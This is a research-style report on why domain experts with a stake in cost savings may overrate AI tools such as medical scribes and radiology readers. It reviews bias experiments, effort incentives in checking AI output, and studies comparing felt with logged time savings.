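# Why domain experts overrate AI systems that promise to cut their costs, and how strong the evidence is

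## What an expert's endorsement of an AI tool measures

Hospitals, law firms, software companies and government offices often decide whether to adopt an artificial intelligence (AI) tool by asking the professionals who would use it. AI developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to grade the output of new models. Both rely on endorsements, which are experts' favourable judgements of an AI tool, given as ratings, survey answers, recommendations or decisions to buy. Many of these experts also have a stake, meaning that a judgement that the tool is good would affect their own or their employers' time, money, status or legal risk. An expert overrates a tool by rating it higher than an independent measure of the same quality supports. Whether stakes cause overrating has to be tested, and some stakes should lower ratings instead.

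A public example from radiology involves Mitchell Katz, an internist by training who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On March 25, 2026, he told a panel of hospital executives that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. AI would read breast scans first and radiologists would check the abnormal ones, with "major savings", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same audience that his network's AI was "actually better than human beings". (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes a similar remark to Katz.) Lubarsky's evidence was that when the AI clears a woman who is not at high risk,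 it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That figure leaves out false alarms, and the Radiology Business article gives no matching figure for radiologists.

Katz may well be right about the technology. But he is responsible for the budget it would relieve, and readers cannot tell from his remark alone how much of his confidence comes from the savings rather than the scans.

### Accuracy, usefulness, comfort and value for money

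An expert who says "this tool is good" may be judging its accuracy (how often the output is right), its usefulness (whether it helps get the job done), its comfort (how it feels to work with) or its value for money (whether the benefits justify the price).

A doctor's endorsement of an AI scribe, which records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, can easily combine judgments about comfort, accuracy and usefulness. Millstein (2025), an internist writing in the Philadelphia Inquirer, called scribes "an all-around win" because they free doctors to engage with patients, capture an accurate synopsis and produce something readable. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, separates these judgments in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She likes her scribe because it saves time and lets her look at the patient instead of the screen, but she often catches it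 making mistakes. When one of her patients with metastatic cancer did not believe the diagnosis, the scribe's note stated that the patient had been misdiagnosed.

Experts can give different answers when researchers ask separately about a tool's efficiency, its accuracy and their satisfaction with it. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 14 emergency physicians who had used an AI scribe for several months. Ten said it made documentation more efficient and nine were satisfied with it, but only six trusted its notes to be accurate. Of the eight who had worked with human scribes, six trusted them. One respondent wrote that the software produced a "lousy history" for most emergency patients but was fine for a doctor who only wanted to fill in a blank for billing. The gap between satisfaction and trust is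 only three people, and trust in a note is an opinion about its accuracy, which an audit might or might not confirm.

*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 52 studies of AI scribes in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally checked the notes, and those that did found substantial error rates, including recurring omissions. A scorecard in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) assesses outcomes separately rather than giving a single verdict. It lists emerging evidence of a benefit for burnout, mixed feedback on time saved, support for note quality so long as a human stays involved, and too little evidence to judge the accuracy of billing codes.

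### The kinds of stake

Experts can have at least six kinds of stake in a verdict, and most of them can push either way.

| Stake | Usual push on the rating | When it weakens or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Own time | Up, if the tool shortens tedious or unpaid work | Down, if the expert bills by the hour; weaker, if the employer fills the freed time |
| Employer's costs | Up, for people who answer for the budget | Weaker, if the work replaced is a small part of spending |
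| Revenue | Up, if the tool raises billing or the number of clients | Down, if the tool shrinks the work that clients pay for |
| Vendor payments | Up, for the vendor's own product | Down, if a competitor pays the expert |
| Legal risk | Down, if the expert answers for the tool's mistakes | Up, if fuller records help to defend a claim |
| Status | Down, if the tool does what earns the expert respect or a job | Up, if the expert championed the tool |

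The financial benefit can be large. A human scribe costs $2,500 to $4,500 a month, according to *Technologies to reduce EHR usability burden*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), so a practice that replaces one with software can save a lot. Revenue can also rise. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system took in $1,004 more per provider each month. Such a gain can come from higher coding intensity, meaning that providers bill their visits under more complex, higher-priced codes. Endorsers sometimes hint at this. On a promotional page from the scribe company Heidi, a paediatrician praises "the ability to capture more of what we do", and the company lists under-coding among the practice's earlier problems. The phrase could refer to fuller notes, fuller bills or both.

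An expert's ties to a vendor can go beyond being paid a fee. Office Practicum, which sells record software to paediatric practices, promotes its AI scribe with the help of two paediatricians on its research and development team who helped select the product. They may know the scribe better than anyone, but they also have a reason to like it.

Legal risk usually gives experts a reason to be critical of the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Scribes Shape Health Care Delivery* points out that clinicians need accurate notes to protect themselves in litigation. Some users in the studies it reviews doubted that they had saved any time once they had edited the drafts. One person can also have stakes on both sides. Gordon gains time from her scribe, but she worries that health systems will use that time to fit in more patients and that AI might one day take her job. Nobody could tell from a list of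 these stakes whether they favor the tool on balance.

### A simple model of a rating

A simple sum helps to keep the parts separate:

**rating = perceived quality + stake effect + leniency + noise**

Perceived quality is what the expert would think of the tool with nothing to gain or lose, and it can be wrong. The stake effect is the part of the rating that would change if the expert's stake changed and the tool did not. It includes deliberate exaggeration, but also the effect of sincere experts checking less carefully because they welcome the good news. Leniency is the rater's general tendency to mark high or low. When all the products under review use AI, leniency includes the rater's attitude to AI in general. That attitude seems to matter, since *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* found that physicians' and psychologists' general attitudes to AI were associated with their acceptance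 of a scribe. Noise is the effect of accidents, such as a bad day or an unusual patient.

Suppose a doctor with no stake in an AI scribe would rate it 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another doctor's rating is 0.5 higher because the scribe might let them leave work earlier, 0.3 higher because they tend to rate generously, and 0.1 lower because they had a bad afternoon. That doctor reports 3.9.

Averaging ratings from many doctors removes some of this error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, it contributes only 0.1 points to the standard error of the average of 100 independent ratings. Differences in leniency also tend to cancel if the panel includes both harsh and generous raters. The bias from a stake that all 100 doctors share does not cancel, so the average stays 0.5 points too high however many doctors join. The same applies to an expert-rater pipeline, the steps by which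 an AI evaluation recruits, pays, instructs and checks experts and combines their ratings. Adding raters with the same stake makes the result more precise but no less biased.

The decisive test therefore holds quality fixed and varies the stake. Researchers could show the same AI-read mammograms to two randomly chosen groups of radiologists, telling one group that any savings will go to their own department and the other that the savings will go elsewhere. Perceived quality and leniency should then be the same in both groups on average, so a difference in their mean ratings, beyond what noise would produce, is the effect of that change in stake. (Estimating a stake effect from ratings that already exist takes more assumptions.)

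The quarrel over Katz's remarks looks a little like this test, because people with opposite stakes judged the same proposal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads would immediately harm and kill patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists* covers a talk in which Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's idea unrealistic. Brunner also questioned the size of the savings, saying that radiologists' labour takes up less than 1% of his department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would probably not rescue its finances. Radiologists stand to lose work and status if Katz is right, but they also know more than most administrators about reading scans, so the dispute can't show whether the two sides disagree because of their stakes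 or their knowledge.

### Four explanations for a gap

More commonly, studies compare ratings with a measurement and find that the ratings are higher. At least four things can cause this gap.

The first is stake-driven bias, the hypothesis at issue. If it is correct, experts' ratings will change when their stake changes, even if the tool stays the same.

Experts can honestly misjudge a tool's savings even when they have no stake in it. People are often poor judges of how long a task took, and a task that feels easier may also feel shorter. It therefore helps to distinguish the felt saving, which users report, from the measured saving, which comes from logs, timed tasks or accounts. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, report both for a medical group in Hawaii. Before the pilot, 25 of 79 providers said they spent at least eight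 hours a week on records outside clinic hours; with the scribe, six did. Software logs showed that frequent users' after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which could have been chance, and their total time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day. Harvey and colleagues suggest an "error in judgment", though they caution that the survey covered all 79 providers and the logs only the 45 frequent users. A physician told Medical Economics (2026) that he and his colleagues had expected to save five or ten minutes a visit but saved only a little. He still thinks the visits feel better for doctor and patient.

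A pilot that recruits enthusiasts can inflate a tool's average rating even if no individual misjudges it. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors would rate a tool 4.5 and the other 70 would rate it 3. The true average is 3.45, but a pilot that recruits only the keen 30 will report 4.5. Real pilots often recruit roughly this way. In the study by Marquis and colleagues, the hospitals' physician group drew its 16 users at random, but only from physicians who had asked for a licence. The Hawaiian providers volunteered, and they also audited their own AI-drafted notes, rating 86.6% of 494 notes as accurate. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias. A stronger design would add blinded ratings, by people who do not know whether a person or an AI produced the work, or a back-check, in which someone independently repeats a randomly chosen part of an evaluator's work.

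Finally, the raters may legitimately count cost as part of value. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites a study in which ear, nose and throat doctors valued efficiency more than accuracy. In *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, one expert says that many physicians will use AI only if they see a clear financial benefit, such as shorter hospital stays that free beds for new patients. *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that staff at two Romanian cancer centres who better understood the costs and financial value of AI used new tools earlier and more consistently, although the study could not establish cause. An expert can weigh price in this way without error, so anyone who reads the overall rating as a measure of accuracy is misreading it.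 Asking about accuracy and cost separately should prevent most of this misreading.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a sound endorsement of a less accurate tool differs from a self-serving one. A firm reviews documents, and each error it misses costs $1,000. A human review costs $100 and misses an error in 5% of documents. An AI review costs $20 and misses an error in 8% of documents.

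| Review | Cost of review | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 5% errors | $100 | $50 | $150 |
| AI, 8% errors | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| AI, 13% errors | $20 | $130 | $150 |
| AI, 30% errors | $20 | $300 | $320 |

If the firm pays for both the review and the errors, it should endorse the AI at 8%, even though the AI is less accurate. An evaluator who compared only error rates would wrongly conclude that the firm overrates it. If each error costs more than about $2,667, however, human review is cheaper.

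Now suppose the client bears the errors and pays the same fee either way. The reviewer saves $80 per document whatever the error rate. At a 30% error rate, the total cost more than doubles, from $150 to $320, but the reviewer still gains by recommending the AI. Even at 8%, where the switch lowers the total cost, the client's expected cost of errors rises from $50 to $80, so the client loses unless the fee falls by at least $30.

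Medicine often divides costs and benefits in a similar way. Doctors gain from lighter paperwork, while an error in a note can carry over into the patient's later records. Researchers quoted in University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* (2026) warn that enthusiasm for less paperwork leads to too little consideration of patients' experiences. Liability shifts part of the cost of errors back to the professional. In the example, a reviewer who paid 32% of the cost of every error would spend $116 per document with either human review or the AI at a 30% error rate, and so would no longer gain by recommending the AI.

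## Laboratory experiments on judgement with money or effort at stake

Economists and psychologists have long run experiments in which they decide who has a stake and in what. Most concern lawsuits and company accounts, though a few recent ones involve AI. Unlike ratings from a hospital pilot, these experiments can show whether a stake changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say.

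People who want a particular answer often reason their way towards it without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. When the answer favours the reasoner's own side, they call the resulting error a self-serving bias. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Opposing fans counted more fouls by each team than its supporters did.

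*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively. A doctor who hopes that an AI scribe will reduce evening paperwork might treat a good note as typical and a bad one as a fluke. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) suggests that memory may also contribute, because the arguments people have made for one side come to mind more easily later, when they are trying to be impartial. An expert who has already argued for buying a tool would then recall its merits more easily than its faults. Neither process requires dishonesty. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

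### Guessing a judge's award

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes the best-known experiment on self-serving bias, which dates from 1995. Participants bargained in pairs. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Before bargaining, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560, and anyone who guessed within $5,000 of that earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side was charged $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. Every $10,000 in the dispute was worth $1 in cash.

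Some participants learned their role before they read the case, and others only after they had made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more and settled less often, as expected if the bias arises while people are reading. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

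In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to remove the bias. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students, whose bargaining results counted towards a course grade. As before, the students could earn a reward for guessing the judge's award accurately. In the 26 pairs who bargained as usual, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of those who bargained as usual.

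The instructions for that exercise also mentioned that plaintiffs tend to expect too much and defendants too little. Some students may have changed their answers because of this hint, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. But when the researchers told participants about the bias in earlier experiments, the gap did not shrink, because people expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

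In an experiment on strike negotiations, *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that extra background about the dispute made people's judgements of a fair outcome more self-serving, perhaps because it gave each side more to select from. Giving a hospital's reviewers a thick dossier on an AI tool may therefore not make them more objective.

### Auditors and company valuations

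Auditors are a closer match for the experts in this report, because their job is to judge something impartially while a client pays them. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules left room for doubt. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when working for the company and 21% when working for the investor.

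The eight-point difference is modest and only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.037). The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but not significantly. But the stake was very weak. The cases were hypothetical, no auditor stood to gain anything, and the groups differed only in what they were told about who had hired them. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

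The researchers then used lay participants to find out whether the bias affects private judgements as well as public statements, and whether money causes it. In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All of them read about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients openly, then each gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients would never see. Agents earned $3 if this private valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set earlier by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance. The private valuations averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

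So paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in this experiment or the motorcycle one. How much it helped is unknown, because neither experiment had an unpaid group for comparison. The rewards were also small. Larger ones might make people try harder, but people would still need to know where they had gone wrong, and the agents had little idea. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were actually $4.2 million below the experts'. Agents could also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, and those whose valuations were that close were no more likely to bet than the rest.

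The effect of money is less clear. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a fixed fee, some a share of their client's result, and some with the prospect of future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, but with only 56 agents spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A financial stake in the result was clearly not necessary for the two sides' valuations to differ, because in a third experiment every agent received a fixed $9, and sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $16.5 million, against $11.3 million for buyers' agents.

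This suggests that a salaried doctor who gets none of the hospital's savings could still come to share the hospital's view of a tool. It also complicates the hypothesis about cost-cutting tools, since loyalty to the employer who wants the savings may influence the expert more than the savings themselves.

### Effort as a stake in checking AI output

The auditors could approve a client's figures or work out their own. People who check AI output have a similar choice, and approval is usually less work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model that choice. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving it alone takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting is the better deal whenever

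**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)**

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and solving the problem takes effort equivalent to 2 points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the AI's answer whenever the AI is at least 70% likely to be right. A correct answer is worth 20 points more than a wrong one, so saving 2 points of effort makes up for a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy. That person knows the AI is less accurate and accepts its answer to save effort. Frequent use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that its users think it is accurate, and even weaker evidence that it is accurate.

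Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could offset the effort. They asked 180 American crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. An AI suggested an answer for each image and displayed a confidence level. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three pay schemes with the same maximum payout.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, images where people beat the AI |
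|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one raised accuracy. Part of the drop in reliance was only apparent, because participants who could earn a bonus on any image often chose to "solve" it and then submitted the AI's answer. Some admitted that they did this for the money. The overall differences in accuracy are only about one percentage point between groups of 60 people, so they need to be replicated. The bonuses had a much larger effect on reliance, even though they were only a few pence per image.

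*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on effort, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as an AI's, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong on purpose. They randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. They scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

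Having to supply the correct figure made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for those who only had to say "incorrect") and would not show this problem. A company using these workers to estimate how often its AI was right would have got a higher estimate from the group with the extra work, even though both groups judged the same suggestions.

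The bonus had no clear effect on any measure, but it was a weak incentive. Participants had a one in ten chance of winning it, so it was worth an average of 7.5p each, on top of a £1.95 fee. Ability may have limited participants more than motivation did. They caught 82% of errors that were mistyped numbers, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. The quality of the first three suggestions also made no clear difference.

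Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their better results. The finding still suggests refining the previous section's model of ratings, which counts a rater's attitude to AI as leniency. If enthusiasts also overlook errors, their attitude raises the quality they perceive as well, and adjusting for leniency would not fully correct their ratings.

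### Overestimating savings without a varied stake

Inflated estimates may also have causes other than a stake in the outcome. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the time people expect AI to save with the time it does save, without varying what anyone stood to gain. They used 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. They asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who had to use the chatbot.

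| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided speed well and misjudged only their speed with the AI. They seem to have overlooked the work of writing prompts, which took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading the replies, which took 37.6. On the easier tasks, the AI made people about 10 seconds slower. When the researchers described a highly intelligent fellow participant who would help, people predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds, much less than they expected from the AI.

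A further experiment with 592 people tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two alone, then everyone chose whether to use AI for the next two. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The first group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on these tasks the people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. Feedback collected after a few days of a pilot may therefore be inflated by the use itself.

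The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, and every task took less than five minutes. Newer AI that works for hours on its own could save a great deal of time on professional work, so the 7.5 seconds is weak evidence about current tools. But the result does show that ordinary people can overestimate a saving several times over when nobody has given them a reason to favour the tool. The crowdworkers did have some stake, since people on a fixed fee gain by finishing early. When doctors report saving more time than the logs record, a similar honest mistake could explain some or all of the gap.

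### Reasons to rate AI too low

Some people instead show algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust the decisions of algorithms and prefer those of people. In their review of earlier research, Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. They describe the wider evidence as mixed. Whether people trust algorithms too little or too much depends on factors such as the difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI, and distrust can fade with experience.

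In their own experiment, half the participants began with three wrong suggestions in a row, which could have caused aversion. These participants were barely more likely to reject correct figures later. But someone who doesn't notice the early errors has no reason to lose trust. Experts notice more errors, at least in their own field, so a specialist might lose trust in a tool that a layperson would still trust.

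People can show this kind of aversion without having a stake, but a professional who fears losing work to AI does have one. The older experiments are relevant here because they produced bias in both directions. Buyers' agents wanted a low value and sincerely arrived at one, about as far below the experts' figure as the sellers' agents were above it. By the same logic, a radiologist whose job is at risk should underrate an AI reader as sincerely as a budget-holder overrates it. This is an extrapolation, as none of the studies reviewed here measures how a threat to someone's job changes their rating of AI.

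Aversion to AI and fear of losing one's job would be hard to tell apart because both produce low ratings. Researchers could compare working radiologists with recently retired ones, who have similar knowledge but no job to lose. If the retired group rated the same AI higher, job risk would be a plausible explanation, although loyalty to the profession might last into retirement.

### From lay participants to professionals

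Apart from the auditors, nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, a local volunteer or a crowdworker. Professionals might do better because they know the subject, have done the task many times and have a reputation to protect.

Domain knowledge should help people detect errors. Many of the crowdworkers who missed violations of the emissions rules had probably never heard of those rules, and an environmental accountant would probably catch more. Higher stakes should help too. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, if the reward and penalty rise tenfold and the effort stays the same, a person who is right 80% of the time accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least 79% likely to be right, up from 70%. But this works only if the professional suffers the consequences of mistakes. If they fall on patients or clients instead, the penalty in the formula is small and the professional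 is again tempted to save effort.

There is less reason to expect experience to cure self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that it does so only if people learn that they are biased and this knowledge changes their judgement. Lawyers who lose a case can blame the judge instead of recognising their own bias, and telling people about the bias had no effect in the laboratory. A doctor who approves a faulty AI note may never hear about the error. Among the auditors, who had five years' experience on average, neither age nor years in the job affected the results.

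Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also offers some evidence of self-serving judgements of fairness, this time among people who bargain over real contracts. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have been answering strategically, that other factors may explain the pattern, and that the study was not an experiment.

Professionals seem likely to be biased in the same direction as lay people, but the size of the effect could be quite different. It probably also depends on how open the question is to interpretation. Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems with no clear answer, and whether an AI tool is "good" is at least as open. A count of the wrong drug doses in 200 notes is much less open to a biased expert's interpretation.

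### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here randomises how much a domain expert would save from an AI tool and then measures how the expert rates it. The auditor experiment used experts and random assignment, but its cases were about accounting, not AI, and the stake was hypothetical. The image experiment used AI and real money, but its participants were crowdworkers, and it recorded whether they accepted the AI's answers, not what they thought of the AI. Beck and colleagues call for tests on experts, for instance of whether radiologists would show the same patterns of trust when an AI flags possible problems in scans.

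Such an experiment need not be very large. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers would need about 63 experts in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that the stake changes ratings by half a point. Detecting a change of 0.2 points would take nearly 400 in each group, which is a large number of radiologists to recruit. Making the stake believable may be harder than finding participants, because a department head has to agree in advance that some departments will keep their savings and others will not.

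The researchers would also have to ask about accuracy and value for money separately, because experts who keep the savings have a fair reason to rate the system as better value, but not as more accurate.

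## Field studies that compare felt time savings with logged time

Several research groups have compared the time professionals think an AI tool saves them with records of the time they spent. These comparisons can show how large the gap between felt and measured savings is, and whether it appears even when professionals have little reason to overrate the tool, but they can't isolate the stake effect. Most of the evidence comes from doctors using AI scribes and programmers using coding assistants.

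### Doctors' impressions and software logs in San Francisco

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) offered its outpatient doctors an AI scribe made by Ambience Healthcare. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2026) followed 310 doctors who started using it between December 2024 and February 2025, and had survey answers from 252 of them.

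The measured saving came from audit logs, the timestamped records that medical record software keeps of what each user does. Researchers can use these logs to add up the time a doctor spent actively reading, writing or editing notes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues divided each doctor's weekly total by the hours of appointments scheduled that week, to make doctors with two clinic days comparable to doctors with five. They then compared the average for the 12 weeks before a doctor started using the scribe with the average for 12 weeks of use. They left out the first four weeks of use, while the doctor got used to the scribe.

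The evidence of a felt saving comes from one survey question about how the scribe affected the time doctors spent on documentation. Of the doctors who answered, 32.5% chose "significantly decreases" and 54.0% chose "somewhat decreases", so 86.5% felt a saving. Only ten doctors thought the scribe made documentation take longer.

Logged time fell from an average of 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour to 17.3, so many of these doctors may have been right that they were saving time. But the doctors who felt they had saved the most time had not reliably done so. For each extra minute of logged time, the odds of a more favourable answer were multiplied by 0.975. The 95% confidence interval was 0.94 to 1.01, which includes 1, the value for no association. Doctors whose logged time had not changed still had a 31.1% predicted chance of reporting a significant decrease. For doctors who had saved 20 minutes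 per scheduled hour, nearly all the time the average doctor had been spending on notes, the chance was only 42.5%.

This does not prove that felt and logged savings are unrelated. Compounded over a ten-minute saving, the estimate implies 29% higher odds of a more favourable answer, with an interval from about 10% lower to 86% higher. The survey was also imprecise, since "somewhat" has no number of minutes attached and two doctors with the same saving could easily choose different answers. Logs also miss work done outside the software. If a doctor used to rehearse a visit on the drive home in order to write it up later, and no longer needs to, the logs don't record that saving.

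Still, a hospital would learn little about which doctors save the most time by asking them. In the logs, doctors who had been slow at notes saved the most, and each additional 10% of visits with the scribe went with about half a minute less note time per scheduled hour. If that relationship is causal, the average level of use (58.7% of visits) accounts for about 2.9 minutes of the 4.9-minute fall. The rest could have other causes, because the study had no comparison group and the doctors were volunteers who made up fewer than a fifth of those eligible.

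### Randomised trials of AI scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual as a comparison group. Over two months, the doctors with scribes used them in roughly a third of visits.

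Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group, which had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds. Comparing Nabla users only with their own earlier times would therefore have shown nearly twice the saving that the comparison with the control group supports. In the full analysis, Nabla cut time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

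Doctors with either product reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion than the control group, and the DAX users' scores improved slightly more. If the relief came mainly from saved minutes, Nabla users should have reported more of it. The logged difference between the two products is uncertain, though. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, puts it at 7.8%, with an interval that barely excludes zero, so DAX may save some time too. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe. Some in the control group had presumably hoped for one, and disappointment could have worsened their survey answers.

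In a University of Wisconsin trial, felt and logged benefits agreed better. Sixty-six practitioners started using Abridge's AI scribe at staggered, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. They spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann 2026) shows that this result barely changes without the most extreme readings. But the estimated reduction in work outside clinic hours shrinks from half an hour a day to 0.19 hours, and loses statistical significance, without the top 3% of readings.

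The table sets reported outcomes beside logged ones, with new figures from the Hawaiian pilot described earlier.

| Study | What clinicians reported | Change in logged note time |
|---|---|---|
| Adler-Milstein and colleagues | 86.5% felt that the scribe saved time | Down 22%, no control group |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Task load down 31.7 points out of 400 | Down 9.5% against controls |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Task load down 39.9 points out of 400 | Down 1.7%, compatible with zero |
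| Afshar and Baumann | Share with high exhaustion down from 56.1% to 35.4% | Down about 22 minutes a day |
| Harvey and colleagues | Feeling rushed down from 14.6 to 6.1 out of 20 | Down 21% per appointment among frequent users, no control group |

Most of the reported outcomes are not estimates of time, so a mismatch within a table row does not necessarily mean the clinicians were wrong. Only the UCSF survey included a question about the quantity that the logs measured.

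Not all clinicians overestimate the time they save. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports comments from scribe users whose logged time in notes had fallen. One doctor estimated a saving of 15 minutes a day, close to what the larger studies measured. Another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

### Sixteen minutes and $167

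The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five American academic health systems. Most of the adopters had opted in, so the two groups differed from the start. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the groups' changes over time rather than their levels.

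For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters' time on notes fell from 2.68 hours to 2.57, while their colleagues' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66. These changes differ by 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes. After adjustments, including for the number of visits, the estimated saving was 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3). Data from adopters alone would have suggested a saving of about 7 minutes, so omitting a control group can understate a benefit as well as overstate it.

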